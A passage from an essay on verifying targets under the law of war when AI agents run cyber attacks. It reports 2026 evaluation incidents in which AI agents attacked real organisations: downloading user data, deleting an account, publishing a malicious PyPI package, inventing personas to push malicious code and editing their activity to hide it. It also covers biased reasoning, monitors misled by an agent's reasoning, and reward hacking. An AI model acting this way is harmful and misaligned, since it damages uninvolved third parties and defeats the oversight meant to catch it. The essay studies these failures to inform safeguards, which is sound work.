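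Armed forces can still act without a criminal trial. Jensen draws on the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative measures such as inquiries, sanctions on individuals and organisational reforms. These measures do not require proof of intent, and they could lead a force to withdraw a faulty agent before it repeats its mistake. Their weakness is that the military would usually be investigating itself.

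A developer's responsibility for an attack depends on how closely they were involved in it. Jensen extends responsibility to people involved in research, production, review and approval. This is too broad if it includes an engineer who improved a general-purpose model two years earlier and never heard of the operation. An engineer who prepares the agent's target list and adjusts its limits for a particular attack is much more like a planner.

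Even civilian developers can face criminal charges. The ICRC quotes a policy of the International Criminal Court's prosecutor that says anyone can commit a cyber-enabled war crime, whether or not they act for a party to the conflict. Prosecutors would still have to prove the required intent or knowledge, and an ordinary programming mistake would involve neither. States also have a duty to prevent violations by technology companies' staff, and the ICRC suggests they start by making the law known to those staff.

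The workshop in November 2025 also considered whether engineers whom companies send to work alongside troops lose their protection from attack. Some experts thought they would lose it only while changing the AI system, and others thought they would lose it for as long as they were available to do so. Under either view, an enemy could lawfully target an engineer who was not legally to blame for anything the agent did. Participants told the Lieber Institute's rapporteur that companies largely lacked expertise in the law of war, and the report concludes that teaching it to engineers must not relieve states or commanders of their duties.

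Jensen concludes that a broad reading of "those who plan or decide" leaves no accountability gap. That is convincing about duties but less so about punishment. The analyst may have trusted the agent, the reviewer the tests, and the commander both, without any of them doing something bad enough to punish. Only the state could then be held responsible, and the clinic's government would have to show what the attackers failed to check, mostly from records that the attackers hold.

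## The 2026 tests in which AI agents broke into real organisations

There is little public evidence of how an agent comes to attack the wrong system, and the best of it comes from organisations that test AI models. In 2026, several of these testers found that their agents had attacked real organisations that had no part in the tests. Four of these incidents happened in Anthropic's tests of its Claude models, and another in tests by the British government.

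IHL did not apply to any of the tests, because there was no armed conflict. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. Even so, each agent had an assigned task, came across systems outside it, and had to work out whether it could act on them, as an agent in a war would have to. The duties to verify a target, resolve doubt and suspend an attack are therefore a reasonable standard for judging the conduct of the agents and the people who ran them.

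### How the exercises reached the internet

All four Claude incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional story and has to retrieve secret information, the "flag", from a target machine by any method it can find. The company Irregular built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic's instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. In each run, one agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours.

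On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own evaluations for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that staff had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and had found three incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

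In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that the search had missed. Anthropic described all four in a longer assessment on 9 September. By then it had scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

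### A real company with the fictional company's name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of one user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the right application for about 1,800 steps without finding the user's name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the website of a real business with almost the same name. Because the names were so similar and the site was reachable from the exercise network, the model treated the site as part of the exercise.

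The model noticed signs of the error and, in its written reasoning, called the site a real website and the people in its database real users. It then downloaded user data and deleted an account, stopping only when it lost access. The model attacked the same business in four runs of the exercise. It eventually recognised in each run that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.

Anthropic later replayed the run up to various points and questioned the model. It answered that the business was real 89 per cent of the time, and that it was authorised to access the system 75 per cent of the time. When the researchers then asked who had given that authorisation, it answered every time that it had none. The model could therefore answer correctly when questioned, but in replays of key moments without any prompting, its reasoning mentioned ownership or authorisation only 1.5 per cent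 of the time.

The website's database also contained accounts with misleading names that referred to a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had left them. An agent unsure whether the site belonged to the exercise could easily have taken these accounts as confirmation. An armed force that runs several agents at once may have the same problem, because one agent could mistake the traces of another's error for evidence that it has found the right target.

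### A package that anyone could install

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. It decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the company to install it. It spent most of the session trying to open a PyPI account. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number, which hacking exercises don't normally involve.

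PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The session ran out of time while the model was preparing another malicious package.

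Early in the run, the model had remarked that the registration page seemed to be on the real internet, and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". One step later it was fairly confident, for poor reasons, that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. It never tested this conclusion systematically. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

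### A target that shut down

The third model was an internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through its exercise, the test environment automatically switched off the target machine after 24 hours. The model then looked for the target elsewhere and ended up on the internet, where it scanned roughly 9,000 systems.

Unlike Mythos 5, it tried hard to find out whether the internet was real. It ran tests and reasoned about the results at length, but concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It then assumed that the machines near its old target were other competitors' targets. It tried to break into several and got into one, which belonged to an unrelated organisation. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

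In July, Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see. But in its later experiments, when researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. When they replaced the real company's name with an invented one, it never stopped. Anthropic points out that even a small chance of stopping at each step could make the model likely to stop eventually, if the chances are independent, though it may still stop too late to protect the owner of the system under attack.

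### An exercise that the agent could not abort

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

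It also kept looking for the flag. It reached a third party's machine and took it for part of the exercise. It gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its budget. The model had considered three times in its reasoning that the machines might be unrelated to the exercise, but it never asked whether it had permission to enter them.

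Anthropic has not studied this incident as closely as the others and considers it less worrying because the model tried to stop. In an experiment that supports this view, researchers replayed the research model's run with a working command for abandoning an impossible task and an assurance that using it would bring no penalty. The model gave up every time within four steps of finding that its target was gone. At least some of the harm therefore came from giving agents a task they could neither complete nor abandon.

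### Why the counts give no error rate

The number of bad runs divided by the number of runs reviewed is a poor measure of how the models behaved. The July figures give six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The September figures give seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The rate falls by a factor of nearly 3,000 although the models behaved no better, because the September total includes a large amount of material in which an agent had little opportunity to attack anyone.

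To calculate an error rate for targeting, we would need to know how often an agent came across a real system and had to decide whether it was the target, and neither total measures that. We would also need a count of every misidentification. Anthropic was looking for serious incidents, so its count might omit a run in which the agent picked the wrong system and failed to get in. The four runs of Opus 4.7 are hardly four separate errors, since the model confused the same two names each time.

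Scanning a system means contacting it to see whether it is there and what it runs, so the figure of 9,000 scanned systems does not count attacks or judgements about ownership. The 15 systems that ran the malicious package indicate how far it spread. Mythos 5 had not selected any of them, and had no information that they existed when it published the package.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

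Anthropic first judged the incidents to be "closer to" an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). On this reading, Claude had followed its instructions and had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, soon criticised this defence and called for better thinking about what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated.

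Within a month Anthropic had moved towards that view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still blamed poor operational security, but also blamed recklessness and motivated reasoning in the models. Motivated reasoning here means that the models may have read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The September assessment used the term "biased reasoning" and conceded that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

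Separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each result from the run in isolation and judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent that way. The gap was smaller for the research model. While it was testing the internet, it read 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, compared with 66 per cent for a separate copy.

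Researchers also changed the evidence Mythos 5 saw just before it committed to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the target was real, it said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet, and not a replica, stopped it from using its planned route to PyPI. In 22 per cent of those replays, it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

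These percentages are rough because the replays used simulated responses and began partway through runs in which the model was already misbehaving, and because AI graders classified most of the answers. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the percentages. Anthropic also used tools designed to read a model's internal activity and found weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but it regards those results as inconclusive. Whether the model believed it was in a simulation remains unsettled. It is much clearer that evidence had little influence on what the model did, which matters more for target verification.

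The July and September interpretations are partly compatible. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the connection had been closed. But the original explanation never fitted Opus 4.7, which caused what Anthropic in July called the most serious impact. That model correctly identified the business as real but treated attacking it as permitted.

Most of this analysis is Anthropic's account of its own product, but the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check it. It has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. Under the agreement, which had an initial term of eight weeks, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to staff about confidential matters. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section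 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation and was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report of August.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

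In AISI's most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases alert people, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented it.

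One agent also left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. The runs were therefore not independent, which is one reason 10 in 122 is not a general rate. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The causes overlap with those of the Claude incidents. The exercise was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it appear to have no solution within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need the instruction. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended. An internet connection that nobody knew about does not explain this incident either.

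AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. This is the best outside support for Anthropic's later interpretation, because a different organisation reached much the same conclusion from a different incident.

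### The conduct measured against an attacker's duties

Much of what these agents did, such as copying a customer database, would not have counted as an attack even in a war, so the full duty to verify targets would not have applied. But an agent trying to disable or destroy something would probably have identified its target in the same way.

Opus 4.7's mistake is the closest to one that an agent might make in a war, where the target is clearly real and the attacker has to establish who uses it and for what. The model decided this from a matching name and a working connection, which is far less evidence than the Tallinn Manual's reasonable commander would need.

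Anthropic's replays suggest that more evidence that the business was real would not have helped. When researchers added a registration record showing that it had existed for years, the share of replays in which the model engaged with its website went from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23 per cent, and almost all of that engagement was reading without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator ended the engagement altogether. So the model responded to prohibitions but did not infer from the facts that the system was off limits. This would be a serious weakness in a war, because a clinic's server may carry no such notice and operators cannot forbid an attack on a system they don't know the agent has found.

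Under Additional Protocol I, doubt counts in favour of civilian status, but Mythos 5 tended to resolve it in favour of continuing. When researchers asked why it was continuing after it had admitted that its actions might cause real harm, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent when challenged to justify going ahead. A commander who lowered an estimate this way when questioned by a lawyer would not be making a careful assessment.

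The research model's tests look more like an attempt at verification, but they failed because the model did not weigh the results evenly. Giving the same results to a separate copy of the model works rather like the reasonable-commander standard, since it shows what an observer would conclude from the same facts without a half-finished operation to protect.

Planners would not normally tell a military agent that it was in a simulation, but they might give it another false premise, such as that everything on a certain network belongs to the enemy. The agent might then explain away a hospital's records as readily as Mythos 5 explained away a genuine certificate. It could also conclude, without being told, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that models trained largely in simulated environments may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure.

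The agents did worst on the duty to suspend. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 continued until they lost access or ran out of time. The research model stopped by itself, but only after it had broken into a third party's system. The Opus 4.6 version tried to stop but couldn't. Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if it had taken three more steps since. A commander's order at the start of a run lasting many hours could therefore stop influencing the agent long before it finds a doubtful target.

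The legal duties fall on people, and in these tests people made mistakes before the agents did. They gave the agents a false description of their surroundings, set no limits on where the agents could look, and did not check that the connection was closed. They also failed to notice what was happening. The January incident came to light in August, and an armed force that learned of an error seven months later would be too late to suspend the attack. If a commander had sent out an agent in the same way, a lawyer would probably examine those decisions before the agent's reasoning.

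### Changes to the test environments

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, including a similar one at Meta. He said, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." His claim is slightly too strong for AISI, whose general security monitoring detected an unusual data transfer on 28 July. The team stopped every run within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had not been monitoring the exercise itself.

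Anthropic has since added live monitoring that looks for agents probing the edges of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is building monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

However, a monitor can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic tested another of its systems, which reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The system flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When it could not see that reasoning, it flagged about half. Margulies suggests that a second system should watch the first. The test implies that a second system checking a target should see the raw evidence before the agent's interpretation.

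Anthropic has also set rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and follows the same rules itself:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and testers confirm this before each one.
- Testers check beforehand that the exercise can be solved, because agents faced with an impossible task tend to look elsewhere.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are in scope.
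- Limits take the form of orders, such as not to use the internet, instead of claims that there is no internet to use.

The last rule changes the wording only slightly, but it makes a large difference if the testers are wrong about the agent's isolation. Falsely telling the agent that it has no outside connection gives it a reason to misread whatever it finds, while an order not to use one still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

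AISI no longer provides open internet access as standard in hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Testers must now justify it each time. AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

That is a sound principle for a laboratory, but an armed force can apply only part of it. It can restrict an agent's tools and the addresses it may contact, but it cannot seal off the operation, because the agent has to work on real networks that civilians may also use. Much more therefore depends on whether the agent recognises that it has reached the wrong system and stops. Anthropic has been changing how it trains its models with that in mind.

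## Training an agent to check its target and stop when in doubt

Developers train an agent's model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text. It then practises tasks in simulated environments that score the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This second stage, called reinforcement learning, shapes how long an agent persists, whether it asks for help and what it does when it gets stuck.

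Training can therefore instil tendencies, but an agent cannot learn from it who currently rents a particular server. Training also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow a rule it can state. Anthropic asked the research model from the 2026 incidents whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model indicated that it would not. In 210 of those 225, it then carried on with the task, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

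### Refusing, obeying and checking

An agent may leave a clinic's server alone because it refuses all attacks, because the server is outside its scope, or because it has checked who uses the server. The reason matters if somebody puts the clinic on the target list by mistake, because the server is then in scope.

An agent that refuses all attacks does not have to distinguish between targets, so blanket refusal suits a product sold to the public. An army that wants an offensive agent will want the refusals removed, and developers can already supply models without some of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain cyber tasks, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A customer who gets the less restricted form cannot rely on refusals to stop the agent from attacking a clinic.

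An agent that obeys its scope will still attack the wrong target, such as a clinic, if the scope is wrong or out of date. Agents also become less likely to obey their scope during a run. Mythos 5 never stopped in Anthropic's replays without a reminder of its scope. With a reminder, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays, but this fell to 55 per cent after one further step.

Besides obeying instructions, an agent with a duty to verify its target would have to look for evidence that the target is wrong, and hold back when evidence is lacking. The research model fell short of this. When researchers showed it only clear evidence that its targets were real, it attacked none of them, but it always went looking for other targets that might be simulated so that it could still finish the task.

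### Developers' rules on cyber attacks and military users

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who uses the company's models. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. It bans exploiting flaws in a system without the owner's authorisation, creating malware, and disrupting critical infrastructure such as power grids and telecommunications networks. It also bans interfering with military bases and operating software for weapons targeting. Customers are responsible for whatever their agents do through tools and connected systems.

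The owner's authorisation is a sensible test for security firms, which companies hire to attack their own systems. It is useless for choosing targets in a war, because neither an enemy army nor a clinic would give permission. An agent trained to look for the owner's consent would have to refuse every wartime attack. If a developer retrained it to accept a commander's order instead, it might stop checking whose system it had found, which is the most important thing to verify.

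Anthropic may adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately limit harm. Earlier guidance from Anthropic allowed selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but kept the bans on weapons and malicious cyber operations. But Anthropic listed cyber operations among the uses of Claude at the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, in a statement about the department. The two documents may not conflict, because "cyber operations" includes defence and an authorised attack may not count as "malicious". Still, an outsider can't tell from them whether the department could use Claude for attacks.

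Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, reports that the arrangement ended when the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms and signed a less strict agreement with OpenAI for classified work. Anthropic said it would work with the department on a smooth transition. OpenAI says its contract protects against mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, though critics question how strong those protections are. A promise about autonomous weapons also may not cover software that disables a server.

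OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, has included a rule that nobody should use them to facilitate war crimes or create cyber weapons. OpenAI also gives approved governments easier access to its models for cyber defence, and names Australia, Japan, Germany and several others as partners. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI says it aims to help legitimate defenders while preventing destructive or disruptive activity, and offensive military operations are usually meant to destroy or disrupt.

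Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic has also supplied custom models to national security customers, so the constitution may not describe the model an armed force would use.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts human oversight ahead even of ethics. Anthropic explains that current models can behave harmfully because of mistaken beliefs. The same priority would be useful in any military agent. An agent that has mistaken a clinic for a headquarters may sincerely believe it is right, so it is safer if it accepts correction even when it is certain.

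### An illustration with rewards

A simple reward model shows how scoring can encourage an agent to check or discourage it. The numbers are an illustration and do not describe any developer's training. Suppose an agent has found a server and believes with probability p that it is the right target. A correct attack earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and stopping earns 0. The average score from attacking is:

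p − (1 − p)L

Attacking beats stopping when this is greater than zero, that is, when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 9 the agent should attack only if it is more than 90 per cent sure, and with L = 99 only if it is more than 99 per cent sure. If a wrong attack carries no penalty, any chance of success is enough to justify attacking. A hacking exercise that scores only whether the agent finds the flag has almost no penalty for a wrong attack.

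Now suppose the agent can ask a human who knows the answer, at a cost of c points. If the target is right, the agent attacks and earns 1. If it is wrong, the agent stops and earns 0. Asking therefore scores p − c on average, and it beats attacking when:

p − c > p − (1 − p)L

This simplifies to p < 1 − c/L. Asking must also score higher than stopping, which it does when p > c. If L = 9, c = 0.09 and the agent is 95 per cent sure, attacking scores 0.50 on average and asking scores 0.86. The agent should therefore ask, even though it would be sure enough to attack if nobody were available to ask.

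| Penalty L | Cost of asking c | Stop if p is | Ask if p is | Attack without asking if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Nobody to ask | Below 0.90 | – | Above 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.09 | Below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.45 | Below 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.95 | Above 0.95 |
| 99 | Nobody to ask | Below 0.99 | – | Above 0.99 |
| 99 | 0.09 | Below 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.999 | Above 0.999 |

When the penalty for asking, c, is small, the agent is less likely to attack without asking, and it abandons fewer lawful targets. As c rises, the range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks, and with L = 9 it disappears when c reaches 0.9.

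A developer could also reward the agent for stopping when the target is wrong. If stopping then earns s points, the agent's best choices are the same as if the penalty were L + s. In practice, the reward and the larger penalty may have different effects, because an agent learns only from actions it tries, and one that never stops during training will never receive the reward.

### Where the illustration fails

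The thresholds depend on the agent's own estimate of p, and an agent can change that estimate instead of its plan. Mythos 5 did this under questioning. Without learning anything new about its target, it lowered the chance that the target was a real outsider from 5 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent, which raised p from 0.95 to at least 0.98. With L = 40 the threshold is about 0.976, so the agent would have had to stop before the revision but would have been allowed to attack after it.

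A supervisor also cannot reliably learn the agent's estimate just by asking for it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when told that operators would not see them, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

An agent that believes nothing is real can pass any threshold. If it assigns probability q to its actions having real consequences, it will treat a penalty of L as qL. With L = 99 and q = 0.01, the threshold falls from 0.99 to about 0.50. Something similar happened when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation. In 76 per cent of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but explained away the people as bots or actors.

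A high reward for a correct attack can also lead the agent to attack targets that are probably civilian. If planners raise the reward from 1 to 1,000 for a very important target, the threshold becomes L/(1,000 + L), which is about 0.09 when L = 99, so the agent would attack a server that was 90 per cent likely to be civilian. Under the law, greater military advantage can justify more incidental harm, but it cannot make a probable civilian object a military objective.

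Proportionality is even harder, because it must be assessed even when p is 1. The harm depends on who else uses the server, and the military advantage may change during the run. A single penalty would fix both in advance, and no lawyer could say how large it should be.

Finally, the illustration assumes that the human knows the answer. A real officer may never have heard of the server and might need a day to find out who uses it. If the officer guesses instead, asking takes little time but no longer protects the clinic.

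### What developers changed after the incidents

OpenAI traced part of the Hugging Face break-in to rewards it had given by mistake. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent in training that had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, although its interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that it had far more control over the machine than anyone had intended, and used that control to change the time. This earned it a positive reward, as if a wrong action in the illustration had gained a point instead of losing any. OpenAI found that such probing increased during one training run.

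The agents had also rarely given up. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it.

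OpenAI now plans to train its models on the risks of unauthorised access and harm to outsiders, and to make them more honest about their uncertainty. Additional reward models will penalise unsafe behaviour during training, with set thresholds for intervening. Even without retraining, running the models with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's coding product, Codex, could cut their tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems in a new test to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This early result is encouraging, but instructions only help while they are in place, and a military customer may replace them with its own.

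Anthropic had a possible remedy before the incidents but left it out. It had built training environments in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them also had new rewards that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, which raises c in the illustration.

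Staff found the version without the environments much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and there was weak evidence that the environments made models lazy. Anthropic released that version, but now considers removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour.

A later experiment supports that conclusion. Researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of these environments. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average fell from about 5.2 for the midway copy to about 2.8 after the extra training, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The test used only 12 scenarios and an AI grader, so the direction of the change is more informative than its exact size.

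Anthropic has also been repairing environments that rewarded cheating. During a roughly month-long freeze that began in April, before the incidents came to light, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments and reinstated them only after fixing them. Some flawed environments still got through because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Newer models behave better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulations. One simulation is a hacking exercise with no solution inside its scope. Another gives the model ordinary programming work that it cannot complete without probing or breaking out of its test environment.

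| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to break out during programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Despite the fall from 82 per cent to about 32 per cent, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did, so the new training may have undone only part of what went wrong with Mythos 5. The rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because a second AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

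### Suitable training data

An agent trained on impossible tasks learns to stop when it is stuck. But an attack on a clinic's server would succeed, so the agent would not get stuck. Training for verification therefore needs cases in which the agent can easily complete the attack but should not.

The most useful training cases would come in pairs that differ in one important fact. In one version, a simulated server runs an army's delivery schedules. The other version looks the same, except that recent customer records show that the army has left and only a clinic remains. An attack earns a reward in the first version and a penalty in the second. The agent should have to look for the important fact, and developers should vary its form. Otherwise the agent may learn only that a file with a certain name means "stop".

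Some pairs should include a mistaken order, in which the commander's list contains the server but the hosting company has since given its address to somebody else. The agent should report the discrepancy and wait. These cases should not include a notice forbidding access, because Opus 4.7 responded to such notices but drew no conclusion from a record showing that its target was a real business.

In other cases, the target's status should change during the run. The agent might verify a military network at the start and find two hundred steps later that the emergency services have joined it. Long runs are important because reminders lose much of their effect within a few steps. Anthropic is already adapting its evaluations to runs of thousands of steps, and the training data would need to include runs of that length.

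Training must reward an agent for stopping only when it had good reason to stop. If every expression of doubt earns a reward, the agent will learn to express doubt even when it has no good reason to. Excuses for giving up already accounted for 18.6 per cent of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5. The training data therefore need many lawful targets on which stopping earns nothing. They also need both questions worth asking and questions the agent could have answered itself.

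Directly rewarding an agent for seeking evidence is risky for a similar reason. When Anthropic rewarded an earlier model for honesty, the model gamed the reward by adding too many disclaimers. An agent rewarded for each check might run dozens that could never change its decision. It would be better to score the decision and credit a check only if a different result would have led the agent to stop.

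Better cases cannot remove one weakness of simulated training, which is that the agent is usually right to think its surroundings are not real. In one computer-use exercise that Anthropic reviewed, Mythos 5 used a colleague's payment card without clear permission and reasoned that this was fine in a test environment. Developers can at least score every action as if it were real, so that the agent never gets credit for reasoning that "this is only a test".

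Somebody also has to label the training cases, and the labels would be most reliable where the law is clear. Lawyers can agree that a working hospital is not a target, but states disagree about whether disabling a computer without damaging it is an attack. An agent trained on clear cases should refer the others to a person.

### Whether the behaviour carries over

Bad habits learned in one kind of task appear to spread to others. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, that model attacked the platform in 38 per cent of runs, while eight of the company's production models never did. This suggests that an armed force should ask how a model learned ordinary programming, as well as how it learned to hack.

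Some evidence suggests that good habits also carry over to situations outside training. The extra environments improved the model's score on the biased-reasoning test, whose scenarios were not part of the training. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also averaged below 2 on a similar test, although Anthropic was not closely tracking that behaviour while training them.

The improvement is uneven, however. Researchers placed Opus 5 at the point in each incident where the original model had gone ahead. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in the research model's incident. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent and held back in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of replays in all three. But when researchers started Mythos 5.1 at the point where the research model had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten steps only about 14 per cent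 of the time. An armed force that tested Opus 5 only on the Mythos 5 incident could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

These replays began in the middle of another model's misconduct, so they may misrepresent how the newer models would behave from the start. The full simulations avoid that problem, but in the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on a network they believed to be real, or they might convince themselves it wasn't, as Mythos 5 did.

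None of these experiments tested whether a model could distinguish a military system from a civilian one. An agent that has learned to leave outsiders alone during a test might also be careful with a hospital's server in a war. It might equally treat everything on an enemy network as a permitted target, because everything inside the exercise was permitted during its training.

### Why training does not discharge the duty

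The people who plan or decide upon an attack must verify its particular target. A tendency that a model acquired in training, months before the attack, does not amount to verification by those people. The ICRC's view is that it never could. Jensen would let a good enough agent apply the rules, but still holds the commander responsible for deploying it.

Training can still count as a precaution. An army teaches soldiers to hold their fire when unsure, and a commander can reasonably take that into account when planning an attack, but must still have the target checked. Similarly, choosing an agent that stops when in doubt, rather than one that does not, would help satisfy the duty to choose the least harmful means.

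The comparison with soldiers fails because a commander can't know a model as well as a unit. An officer who has worked with a unit for a year has seen how it behaves under pressure. Anthropic had full access to both versions of Mythos 5 and still misjudged the effect of leaving out the training on impossible tasks. A commander who receives a finished model under a contract will usually know much less about it than its developer does.

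The content of the training matters too. In *Evaluating the New Constitution* (2026), Shany, a law professor at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, asks what it could mean in armed conflict that Claude's constitution does not name human rights explicitly. A similar question arises about the law of war, because a model that has learned to avoid harm in general may not have learned that an object should be presumed civilian when its status is in doubt. Careful wording in a prompt may not make up for that several hundred steps into a task. Some limits therefore need to hold whatever the agent has concluded about its target.

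## Limits built into an agent's tools

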